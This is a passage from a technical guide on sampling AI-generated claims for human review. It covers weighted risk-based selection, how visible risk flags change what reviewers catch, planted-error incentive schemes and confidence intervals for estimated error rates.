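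In experiments with 50 trials per dataset, Sfyraki and Wang's nearly constant rule did about as well as the equal mixture, and both beat uniform selection with a model that was never retrained. Most of the gain in these tests therefore seems to come from retraining. Retraining may also explain some of the 30–35% saving that Zrnic and Candès reported for retraining and directed selection together. A team that tests risk-based selection should compare it with uniform selection that uses equally good predictions.

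### Tax audits that serve both purposes

The case for risk-based selection is stronger when the checks also have to find errors. Henderson and colleagues designed Adaptive Bin Sampling to replace the US tax authority's separate random and targeted audits. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would uncover. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins, gives bins with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, and picks returns at random within the chosen bins. Horvitz–Thompson weights provide an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. One setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions, and another sets a minimum chance of selection for every bin.

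The team simulated 600 audits a year for 2006 to 2014, using past random audits whose results were known. The table shows the revenue found and the errors in the estimated average underpayment, as percentages of the true average.

| Selection and estimate | Revenue found | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only, estimate from a model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% |
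| Highest predictions plus 10% random, estimate from a model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same, estimate from the random 10% only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precise setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Audits chosen with the more precise setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much money as random audits, with a standard deviation 1.7 times as large. Henderson and colleagues call the 1.7 a ratio of variances, but the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is about 2.8 times as large by their own numbers. With this setting, 38% of audits were of taxpayers who owed little or nothing more, compared with 53% for random selection.

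The fourth and last rows show why the estimate should use all the checks. Both methods found about the same amount of money, but the estimate from the random tenth alone was much noisier. In the report of 1,000 claims, an estimate from 30 random checks would have a standard error of about 5 points. A mixture with a = 0.3 also selects 30% of its checks uniformly, but its estimate weights all 100 verdicts and has a standard error of 2.4 points, even with the overconfident score.

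### Sampling what the search discarded

Lawyers use a simpler safeguard. In US lawsuits, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full. Software ranks the documents, and people read those above a cut-off. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for one such program, calls the unread documents below the cut-off the discard pile. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of this pile to estimate the elusion rate, the share of its documents that are relevant.

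A reviewer of AI output can do the same after top-risk selection. In the example, the reviewer could check the 70 claims with the highest scores and a random 30 of the other 930. Every claim outside the top 70 then has a 0.032 probability of being checked, almost the same minimum as in the mixture. This plan finds about 30 errors on average, compared with 18 for the mixture with the overconfident score. But its standard error is 3.9 points rather than 2.4, because only 30 checks represent 93% of the report.

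A low elusion rate can still mean many missed errors, because the discard pile is usually large. If the reviewer used all 100 checks on the high-risk stratum, the elusion rate would be only 4.7%, but more than half of the report's errors would remain. The reviewer should therefore multiply the rate by the size of the pile to estimate the number of missed errors, then compare that with the number found.

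The test also depends on which documents count as discarded. Relativity's discard pile contains only documents that nobody has coded, and its manual warns that the test does not check for human error. In a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan, described by the law firm Sidley, the sample also had to cover documents that the producing side had read and judged irrelevant. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, advises sampling both reviewed and unreviewed documents. For AI output, a second person would recheck some of the claims that the first reviewer marked correct.

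### When the random checks find no errors

A random sample of low-risk segments often contains no errors, which does not mean that there are none. If a share p of the segments is wrong, the chance that m random checks all come out right is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

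If all 38 low-risk checks under Neyman allocation come out right, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/38, or 7.9%, on the error rate, and the exact formula gives 7.6%. Up to about 45 of the 600 low-risk claims could still be wrong. The reviewer would need about 300 checks that find no errors to lower the limit to 1%.

The rule assumes that every segment in the group has the same chance of selection and that the reviewer recognises every error. It therefore does not apply to all 100 checks of a risk-weighted sample taken together, but it can apply to the checks within one stratum if every segment in that stratum had the same chance of selection.

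When the sample does contain errors, calculating the limit requires a longer formula. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* gives an example from document review. If a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains at most seven relevant ones, the elusion rate is below 1.33% at 95% confidence.

### Choosing a

Hesterberg usually gives the original distribution a share between 0.1 and 0.5, and found that the exact value matters little unless it is close to zero. He prefers larger shares when the targeted distribution may fit poorly or when one sample is used for several estimates. In a small test, he estimated the probability of a rare event and the mean of the same variable. Compared with purely targeted sampling, giving the original distribution a share of 0.1 raised the mean squared error by about a tenth for the rare event's probability, but reduced it by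 a factor of about 170 for the mean.

The table compares the probabilities from Neyman allocation with those from the overconfident score, using several values of a and an average of 100 checks on the example report. The fifth column shows the results if 6% of the low-risk claims are wrong instead of 2%.

| a | Most that one error can add (points) | Standard error, Neyman probabilities | Standard error, overconfident score | Same, 6% of low-risk claims wrong | Errors found, overconfident score |
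|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fixed limit | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 8 |

Even a = 0.5 reduces precision by only about a tenth of a point when the probabilities are good, and it more than halves the standard error with the overconfident score. The main drawback of a higher a is that the reviewer finds fewer errors.

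For a score that nobody has tested on similar outputs, a share of 0.5 is a sensible start because it minimizes the larger of the two guaranteed limits. If finding errors matters too, 0.3 is a reasonable compromise. The number of checks, n, also matters because one error can raise the estimate by up to 1/(a × n). With a share of 0.1, that is 10 percentage points for 100 checks but only 1 point for 1,000.

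The reviewer should also consider how tightly the sample can bound the error rate in the low-risk stratum. With the overconfident score and no floor, the stratum gets three checks on average. If all three segments are correct, the exact formula still allows an error rate as high as 63%. If every checked segment is correct, that limit falls to roughly 14% with a = 0.3, which gives the stratum about 20 checks, and to roughly 9% with a = 0.5, which gives it about 32.

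To refine the choice of a, the team can estimate S for several values by applying Horvitz–Thompson weights to verdicts on earlier reports. But confident errors are rare, so the estimate may depend on two or three claims, and if the old verdicts happen to include no confident errors, a = 0 will look better than it is. It is safer to choose a value somewhat above the calculated best, fix it before the draw, and return to 0.5 when a new model writes the reports.

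## What reviewers overlook when risky segments are marked for them

A risk score can decide which segments a person checks without being shown to that person, who needs only the list of selected segments. Many review tools still mark the risky segments to try to help reviewers find more errors. Experiments suggest that marks help people correct some of the marked errors, but sometimes make them miss more errors elsewhere. Weighting cannot correct for these missed errors, because the inclusion probabilities contain no information about how carefully the reviewer looked.

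### Code reviews that start from an automated review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with planted issues, from duplicated code to faulty logic. The developers wrote 24 reviews unaided, 24 starting from a GPT-4 review, and 24 starting from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that a machine had generated them.

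| Starting point | Issues in final review (average) | Planted issues found (median) | Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 50% | 484 |
| GPT-4 review | 11.8 | 50% | 371 |
| Complete review | 9.6 | 100% | 407 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, which made their reviews longer, but they found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and the others GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6, so most of what it added was minor. For example, it suggested adding comments to code that was already clear, but missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

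GPT-4's reviews already covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If the developers kept all of those, they found only about one in seven of the remaining issues themselves (8 of the 58 percentage points). Developers without an automated review found half of all planted issues. This comparison is rough, because it mixes a median with an average and because the issues GPT-4 missed may also be harder for people to find. But the locations of the developers' comments are consistent with it. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines with or without GPT-4's help, but together the reviews that started from GPT-4's covered fewer different lines, because developers tended to comment where GPT-4 had commented.

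The experiment was too small to show that the automated reviews made no difference. The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost zero, but the 95% interval runs from about half to twice the odds. The automated reviews also did not save time. Even developers who started from a complete review had to read each comment and compare it with the code.

Automated reviewers have improved greatly since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. If developers accepted all of those comments and found one in seven of the other bugs, they would catch about 76%, compared with 50% for unaided developers in the older experiment.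 The two studies used different bugs, and nobody has tested this with human reviewers, but better marks could make up for some neglect of the unmarked code.

The bugs left unmarked may be the ones people also overlook. The agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had noticed before the change was accepted, but only 64.2% of those people found afterwards. Agents also did worse on bugs that required reasoning about code outside the change, and much worse on one company's private code.

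### Highlighted words in translations

In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues studied highlights that mark words without explaining what might be wrong. The study involved 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main task, which was to correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. For each language, three translators worked without highlights, and three worked with each of three kinds of highlight. The first kind marked words that at least two of three other translators had changed beforehand, the second came from a model trained to detect translation errors, and the third was based on the translation model's uncertainty.

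The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as swapped numbers and missing negations.

| Highlights | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% |
| Earlier human edits | 65% | 63% |
| Trained error detector | 62% | 60% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |

Translators with highlights corrected 16–20 percentage points more of the planted errors than those without, a clearer benefit than in the code reviews. But translators with uncertainty highlights still left 40% of the planted errors in the text, even though the highlights covered all of them.

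The results for individual errors suggest that the gain came from the errors that were marked. The trained detector marked six of the planted errors in both languages, and its highlights raised the share of these that translators corrected from 61% to 78%. It missed three in both languages, and translators corrected 39% of those without highlights and 36% with them. One of the three was a phrase that was not in the original. All six translators who worked without highlights corrected it, but only three of the six who saw the detector's highlights did. With so few errors and translators, these figures are only suggestive.

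For the rest of the text, the effect depended on the language. The table shows the share of characters that translators changed. For comparison, Sarti and colleagues identified which words would have been highlighted for the translators who worked without highlights.

| Language and text | Marked words, highlights visible | Same words, highlights hidden | Unmarked words, highlights visible | Same words, highlights hidden |
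|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, medical | 18–26% | 5–8% | 5–11% | 2% |
| Italian, social media | 35–42% | 19–23% | 13–18% | 4–7% |
| Dutch, medical | 17–21% | 17–21% | 5–7% | 8–9% |
| Dutch, social media | 25–33% | 33–39% | 7–11% | 15–17% |

Dutch translators with highlights changed less of the unmarked text than those without, as one would expect if the marks drew their attention away from it. Italian translators with highlights changed more of both the marked and the unmarked text. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a role. The result may also reflect how little the three Italian translators without highlights edited: they changed 5% of the text, compared with 14% for their Dutch counterparts.

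More editing did not reliably reduce errors. Other translators counted the major errors left in a sample of the finished texts. In Italian, they found 19 after editing without highlights, 6 with highlights from earlier human edits, 28 with the detector's highlights and 42 with the uncertainty highlights. In Dutch, the counts were 24, 32, 30 and 18, in the same order. The improvement on planted errors therefore does not show that highlights made the whole translation better.

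Most of the translators said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors. Their results on the planted errors suggest otherwise, so reviewers' own accounts are a poor measure of whether marks affect them.

### Highlighted tokens in code

Marks have little effect if people learn that they are uninformative. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers fix three short pieces of code written by Codex, an early code-writing model. Each programmer fixed one piece without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had usually changed when fixing the same code. The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code.

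The low-probability highlights gave no measurable benefit. They often marked correct code, such as the name of a new variable, where many choices would have worked. One programmer described them as noise and said, "I completely ignored it." Programmers were about 10% faster with highlights based on earlier edits than with low-probability highlights. They passed 50% of the tests with the edit-based highlights and 38% without highlights, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

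In the experiment, highlighting the tokens that other programmers had usually changed reduced the share left unedited from 53.5% to 35.3%. Highlighting low-probability tokens made little difference, with 76.8% left unedited without highlighting and 73.9% with it.

Programmers seem to have given the unmarked code as much attention as they did without highlights. When highlights were based on earlier edits, 87.1% of unmarked tokens survived. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this with 79.3% of all tokens in the version without highlights, but that figure includes the faulty tokens that programmers tended to change anyway. Excluding those, the survival rates they report give about 87% for the same unmarked tokens in the version without highlights. However, the highlights covered most of the errors, so there was little in the unmarked code to overlook.

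One task did contain an unmarked fault. Deleting the single highlighted character made the program pass all the tests, but it still failed in a rare case they did not cover. Three of nine programmers who saw this highlight submitted the faulty version, compared with two of eleven without highlights and three of ten with low-probability highlights. These numbers are too small to show a difference.

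### Marks that replace checking

Marks can also change whether people consult outside sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow the answer's links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step in a diagram, or colours on individual words.

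People who saw scores for each step clicked on links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web for fewer questions (24.7% compared with 34.2%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability for themselves, so they saw less need for other sources. This is a serious risk for reviewers of AI output, because a risk score cannot replace a check against the source.

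Colouring individual words instead raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Because half of the answers were wrong, the extra agreement did not improve accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The three displays used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the differences between them may not be due to the level of detail alone.

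People may like highlighting without finding more errors. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 participants to rate ways of showing scores for how well a source supported each part of an answer. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase and found it easier to check than plain text. Showing the scores also increased their trust in the system, although about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. The study did not measure how many errors people found.

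### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their marks differed in quality. In the code reviews, GPT-4 covered fewer than half of the planted issues, so a developer who relied on it missed most of them. When developers received a review that covered all the planted issues, they usually reported all of them. In the translation study, each kind of highlight covered at least 62% of the planted errors.

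Explanations may also matter. The complete code reviews described each issue, and developers accepted nearly all of them. The uncertainty highlights in the translations also covered every planted error, but they only coloured words, and translators changed only 20–25% of the highlighted text. Translators who see many correct words highlighted have good reason to ignore some of the highlights. Programmers in the token study asked for explanations because they could not tell whether to delete a highlighted token, change it or add something.

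The studies also measured different outcomes. Researchers know where planted errors are, so they can tell clearly whether people found them, but these errors are only a small part of what is wrong with a text. In the translation study, counting every remaining error made the same highlights look much less helpful than counting only the planted ones.

None of these experiments closely matches checking a sample. The developers and translators worked through a whole text and could skip any part of it. A reviewer with a list of 100 selected claims has to give a verdict on each one, flagged or not. The reviewer can still check unflagged claims less thoroughly, for instance by confirming that a number appears in the source without checking that it comes from the right experiment.

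### How flags bias a correctly weighted estimate

Until now, the example report has assumed that every check gives the right verdict. Suppose instead that the reviewer recognises only some of the wrong claims, and that flags affect how many. If d is the share of wrong claims that the reviewer recognises and a is the share of right claims that the reviewer mistakenly calls wrong, the share of claims called wrong is on average

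m = p × d + (1 − p) × a

where p is the true share wrong. Weighting makes the estimate unbiased for the average of m over the whole report, which can differ from the true error rate.

The table uses invented values for d and a. The sample follows the Neyman allocation of 22, 40 and 38 checks and uses the correct weights. The true error rate is 8.2% throughout.

| Flags the reviewer sees | Wrong claims recognised, flagged | Wrong claims recognised, unflagged | Right flagged claims called wrong | Expected estimate |
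|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | – | 6.6% |
| On high-risk claims | 95% | 60% | 0% | 6.3% |
| On high-risk claims | 95% | 60% | 10% | 6.9% |
| On high- and medium-risk claims | 95% | 60% | 0% | 7.4% |

In the second row, the reviewer recognises 38 of the 40 errors in the high-risk stratum but only 25 of the 42 elsewhere (all figures scaled up to the full report). More checks would not help, because a reviewer who judged all 1,000 claims this way would still report an error rate of 6.3%, with no sampling error to suggest that the figure was wrong.

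The estimate in the third row is closer to the truth only because two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The reviewer misses about 19 wrong claims and marks six correct ones as wrong. The estimate in the last row is more than a point higher than in the second, although the only change is that the program flags more claims in the same report. A team that lowered its flagging threshold between two months could therefore mistake such a rise for a decline in the system's accuracy.

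Flagging risky segments can also distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a second system writes a report with 82 wrong claims, of which only 20 are flagged. With the recognition rates in the second row, its estimated error rate is 5.6%, compared with 6.3% for the first system. The second system looks better because the risk score misses more of its errors. If the reviewer saw no flags and recognised 80% of the wrong claims everywhere, both estimates would be 6.6%, which is too low but allows a fair comparison.

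If the team knows d and a for each group of claims, it can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (m − a) / (d − a)

In the third row, the reviewer calls 44% of the flagged claims wrong, and (0.44 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) gives the correct 40%. For the unflagged medium-risk claims, 6% divided by 0.60 gives 10%. Measuring d is difficult, especially for unflagged claims, where natural errors are rare.

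### Hiding the score and changing the order

The simplest protection is to hide the risk scores and flags while the reviewer judges the sample. The reviewer may still guess from the content which claims look risky, but the program no longer adds a hint. The program should also hide the inclusion probabilities and the strata, because they reveal the score. Under top-risk selection, hiding the flags achieves little if the reviewer knows how the claims were chosen, because the reviewer can then infer that every claim in the sample has a high risk score.

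A random order helps for similar reasons. If the list runs from high risk to low, the reviewer soon notices that errors are becoming rare and may check the later claims less carefully. Tiredness, which Huang and colleagues noticed in their pilot, also affects the low-risk claims most because they come last. Missing one error among those claims lowers the estimate in the example by about 16 errors. Shuffling spreads tiredness evenly over the strata, but it doesn't make the reviewer more accurate overall.

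Shuffling claims individually can waste time if several depend on the same source or passage. The program can instead group those claims and shuffle the groups.

Hiding the flags has a drawback if the reviewer also wants to repair the report, because visible marks helped translators correct planted errors. The reviewer can get the benefits of both hidden and visible flags by first reading the report without them, judging each claim and saving the verdict. The program then reveals the flags, and the reviewer rechecks flagged claims that seemed right the first time. Tufano and colleagues suggest a similar order for code, in which the reviewer sees the automated review only after submitting their own comments.

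In the example, a reviewer who recognises 80% of wrong claims would identify about 7 of the 22 flagged claims as wrong on the first reading and take a second look at the other 15, so the extra work is modest. The estimate should use the first verdicts, because only flagged claims get a second look. If the second look raised recognition of flagged errors to 95%, the final verdicts would give an estimate of 7.2% instead of 6.6%, which is closer to the truth but again depends on which claims the program flags. Corrections to the text should use the final verdicts.

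A team can also measure how flags affect its own reviewers by showing the flags on only a random half of the flagged claims. To distinguish reliably between reviewers recognising 80% of errors and 95%, the team would need about 70 wrong claims in each half. If 40% of flagged claims are wrong, that requires roughly 350 flagged claims in total, which the team could collect over several reports.

### Planted errors and the incentive to check

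Hiding the flags or randomizing the order doesn't show how many errors the reviewer misses. A team can measure this by planting errors with known answers, as the translation study did, among both flagged and unflagged claims. The share the reviewer catches in each group estimates d for that group. The team has to exclude planted claims from the report's error rate and restore the original text before anyone uses the report.

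The planted errors need to resemble the errors the system actually makes. Without highlights, translators corrected every instance of an added phrase but none of three wrong acronyms. A team that planted only additions would wrongly conclude that its reviewers catch every error. For AI-written research papers, a realistic planted error might be a real number attributed to the wrong experiment.

A few planted errors give only a rough correction. If the team plants 20 among the unflagged claims and the reviewer's true recognition rate is 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. In the second row of the table above, dividing by 0.49 instead of 0.60 would raise the estimate of unflagged errors from 42 to 51, and dividing by 0.71 would lower it to about 35. Checking planted errors also takes time away from real claims, so it makes sense to combine the results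 from many reports checked by the same reviewers.

Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to look carefully. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse workers who receive an AI's answer and can either accept it or spend effort checking it. The employer sees only whether the final answer is right. If the AI is wrong with probability p and a worker who makes an effort e corrects a share q(e) of its errors, the final answer is right with probability

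1 − p × (1 − q(e))

When p is small, effort barely changes this probability, so paying for accuracy gives the worker little reason to try. Yin, Su and Li prove that if pay rises linearly with accuracy and workers care only about their expected pay, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Payments can grow more slowly under more complicated rules, but under any rule based only on accuracy they must rise without limit as the AI's errors become rare. Random spot checks and comparisons between workers do not avoid this.

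Visible flags make the problem worse for unflagged claims. Suppose carefully checking a claim costs the reviewer effort worth $1, each correct verdict earns $8, and a reviewer who doesn't check a claim calls it right. In the Neyman sample, 40% of the flagged claims are wrong, so checking one raises the reviewer's expected pay by $3.20. Only about 6% of the unflagged claims are wrong, so checking one adds only $0.49, less than the effort costs. If the flags are hidden, each claim has, to the reviewer, about a 14% chance of being wrong. Checking it then adds $1.08, so the same payment makes it worthwhile to check every claim.

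Yin and colleagues propose making the AI's answer deliberately wrong in a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 10% of the claims contain planted errors and each one caught earns $10, checking a claim is worth $1 to the reviewer, however rare natural errors are. The employer knows the right answer to every sentinel task, so it can pay the bonuses without verifying anything else.

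Their prediction-corrected estimator combines this with risk-based selection by dividing each correction by both the inclusion probability and the probability that the worker catches an error. If workers catch 80% of the AI's errors, dividing by the catch probability multiplies each correction by 1.25. The estimator uses only the ordinary tasks and gives them more weight to make up for leaving out the sentinel tasks.

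In simulations, the method cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision on post-election survey data, and about 70% less on protein data. The simulated workers followed the assumed relationship between pay, effort and accuracy exactly, and the researchers knew that relationship. The model also leaves out false alarms. A real reviewer who earns a bonus only for finding errors might call doubtful claims wrong to be safe, so a team using this scheme should include claims known to be right and penalise reviewers who reject them.

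Real reviewers may also learn to recognise sentinel tasks. If planted errors are cruder than natural ones, reviewers can earn the bonus by looking only for crude errors, and the measured recognition rate will be too high. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people have since corrected. These look natural by definition, but they include only errors that somebody found. If the earlier reviewers saw flags, these mistakes will come mostly from flagged segments and will give little evidence of how often reviewers overlook errors in the rest.

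## Reporting the error rate and its uncertainty

The example sample had 9 errors in 22 high-risk checks, 4 in 40 medium-risk checks and 1 in 38 low-risk checks, which gave an estimated error rate of 8.7%. Anyone acting on that estimate also needs to know how far off it could be. The standard error calculated from these verdicts is 2.2 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 4.3% to 13.1%.

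### When few errors turn up

Statisticians call this a normal interval because it assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a bell curve, which they do poorly when errors are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, point out that if a sample contains no errors, the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, as if the reviewer were certain. In one test in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), normal intervals for an event with a true rate of 1% contained that rate in only 21.4% of samples. The sample size works out at about 24, so almost four in five samples contained no event.

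A stratified sample can have the same problem without looking unusual, because the reviewer still finds errors in the other strata. In nearly half of all draws from the example report, the reviewer finds no errors in the 38 low-risk checks, and the low-risk stratum then adds nothing to the calculated standard error. With 9, 4 and 0 errors in the three strata, the estimate falls to 7.1% and the interval narrows to 3.9–10.3%, although the reviewer has no good reason to be more certain. Over all possible draws, the normal interval misses the true rate of 8.2% about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Roughly nine in ten of those misses occur in draws with no low-risk errors.

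### Intervals built from each stratum

The bootstrap is a popular alternative. A program draws 22, 40 and 38 verdicts at random, with replacement, from the respective strata and recalculates the estimate. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. Resampling within strata follows the sampling plan, but it can't produce an error in a stratum where the reviewer found none. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like normal ones, contained the true value too rarely in simulated uniform samples. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021) reports that in antibody surveys with imperfect tests, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals had coverage below 90% in most cases.

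For a single stratum, an exact interval gives a sensible upper limit even when the checks find no errors, because it contains every error rate that the observed count doesn't rule out under the binomial distribution. For 1 error in 38 checks, it runs from about 0.1% to 13.8%. Adding up the upper limits of all three strata, weighted by size, gives a far too cautious result, because the samples are unlikely to understate the error rate in every stratum at once.

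*Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) adapts the exact interval to weighted samples as a whole. The method replaces the number of checks with the number of uniform checks that would give the same standard error, here 157. It then applies the exact formula to 13.6 errors in 157 checks. *kg nchs* (Ward, 2019) provides a command for this in the statistics package Stata. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) uses the method to decide what to publish, and its *Health, United States* prints an asterisk in place of a percentage that fails its tests of sample size and interval width. But the method relies on the calculated standard error, so it also understates the uncertainty when one stratum happens to show no errors.

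A Bayesian interval works from the strata directly. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, developed it for legal document searches, to estimate what share of the relevant documents a search had found. Adapted to an error rate, it has three steps:

1. For a stratum with r errors in n checks, the program draws a plausible error rate from the distribution Beta(r + 0.5, n − r + 0.5).
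2. It uses that rate to draw a number of errors among the stratum's unchecked claims, and adds the errors already found.
3. It adds up the strata and divides by the total number of claims.

After tens of thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Webber compared nine methods and found this one accurate in all the conditions he examined.

| Method | 9, 4 and 1 errors found | 9, 4 and 0 errors found |
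|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3–13.1% | 3.9–10.3% |
| Bootstrap within strata | 4.5–13.7% | 3.8–10.7% |
| Exact limits of the strata, added up | 2.9–21.7% | 2.9–19.0% |
| Korn–Graubard | 4.8–14.2% | 4.2–11.1% |
| Bayesian, by stratum | 5.8–15.1% | 5.0–12.5% |

The Bayesian interval contains the true rate in about 95% of draws from the example report, so it is a good default for a plan with a few strata. It works less well for plans with many small strata, because the 0.5 acts like half an extra error in each one. A stratum with no errors in ten checks would still have an average plausible error rate of 4.5%. Liu and colleagues also found intervals that were too narrow in small strata.

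The Korn–Graubard interval still applies when every segment has its own inclusion probability, even if there are no strata. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) tested a more cautious method. It reached its intended coverage in every simulation, but its intervals were often two or three times as wide as the other methods' intervals when the weights varied a lot.

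### How many uniform checks a sample is worth

Many statistics programs report an effective sample size, which should be the number of uniform checks that would give the same precision. They usually calculate it with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², summed over the checked segments

In the example, 22 claims have a weight of 4.5, 40 have 7.5 and 38 have 15.8. Leaving aside the finite-population correction, the plan is as precise as about 151 uniform checks. The formula gives 1,000² / 12,178, or about 82, so an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that unequal selection had wasted 18 of the 100 checks.

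The formula is inaccurate here because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package that calculates Kish's measure, calls such weights "haphazard". *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish had in mind weights that vary for reasons other than efficiency. von Davier (2026), in *A Corrected Welch–Satterthwaite Equation*, derives the formula as a special case in which all the variance components are equal. In the example, a verdict has a variance of 0.24 in the high-risk stratum but only 0.02 in the low-risk one, where the weights are large.

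Kish's figure would be correct for a quantity unrelated to risk. If the reviewer used the same 100 checks to estimate how many claims cite a newspaper, and such claims were equally common in all three strata, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 82 uniform checks. But Spencer (2000) notes in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that an unweighted average would do at least as well for such a quantity.

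Spencer offers a correction for outcomes that are related to the selection probabilities. The design effect, which is the variance of the plan divided by that of a uniform sample of the same size, is approximately

(1 − ρ²)(1 + v) + (α/σ)² × v

Here v is the variance of the weights relative to their squared mean, ρ is the correlation between verdicts and selection probabilities, σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts, and α is the intercept of a straight line fitted to the verdicts. For the example, the short formula gives 1.08, or an effective sample size of 92. This sample size is still too low because the formula assumes that the spread of verdicts around the line is the same at every weight. Spencer's full formula, without this assumption, gives about 142. Most of the remaining difference comes from fixing the number of checks in each stratum, which his formula doesn't cover.

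The effective sample size is simpler to calculate from the standard error, as p(1 − p) divided by the square of the standard error. Kish's figure is still useful for detecting very large weights. With the overconfident score and no uniform floor, Kish's figure drops to about 8.

### Claims that share a source

If the reviewer randomly draws claims one at a time from a finished report, the intervals above hold for that report even if many of its claims rest on the same source. This is because the intervals measure the uncertainty from random selection, and the reviewer selects claims without regard to their sources. This reasoning does not apply when a team samples whole groups of claims or wants to estimate how often the system will be wrong in future reports.

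Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much uncertainty can grow when test problems share a template. A small language model's score on 100 school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval stayed the same width, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

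If m checked items come from each source, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ now stands for the correlation between outcomes from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the mathematics templates, but only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Suppose a team checks five claims in each of 20 reports. With a correlation of 0.03, the 100 checks are worth about 89 independent ones, and with 0.74 they are worth 25. Nobody can choose between these figures without data on earlier reports.

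Resampling whole sources accounts for the correlation but works poorly when there are few sources. With ten templates, such intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu did better by estimating ρ from separate data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the factor above. On the concentrated samples, these wider intervals contained the model's true average score 93–98% of the time. A team that has checked only one report cannot measure how much reports differ, so it should give an error rate for that report and not for the system.

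### An audit of claims that a verifier had accepted

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) gives enough detail for a reader to recalculate its error estimate. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims, compared them with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, and sent back for rewriting any claims that contradicted the passages. The team ran this process three times with each of four ways of finding passages, and estimated how many of the 14,274 claims that GPT-4.1-mini accepted were wrong.

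The team took 300 accepted claims, 75 for each way of finding passages, and had GPT-5.4 judge them again. Its judgment differed on 11. A physician then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's judgments.

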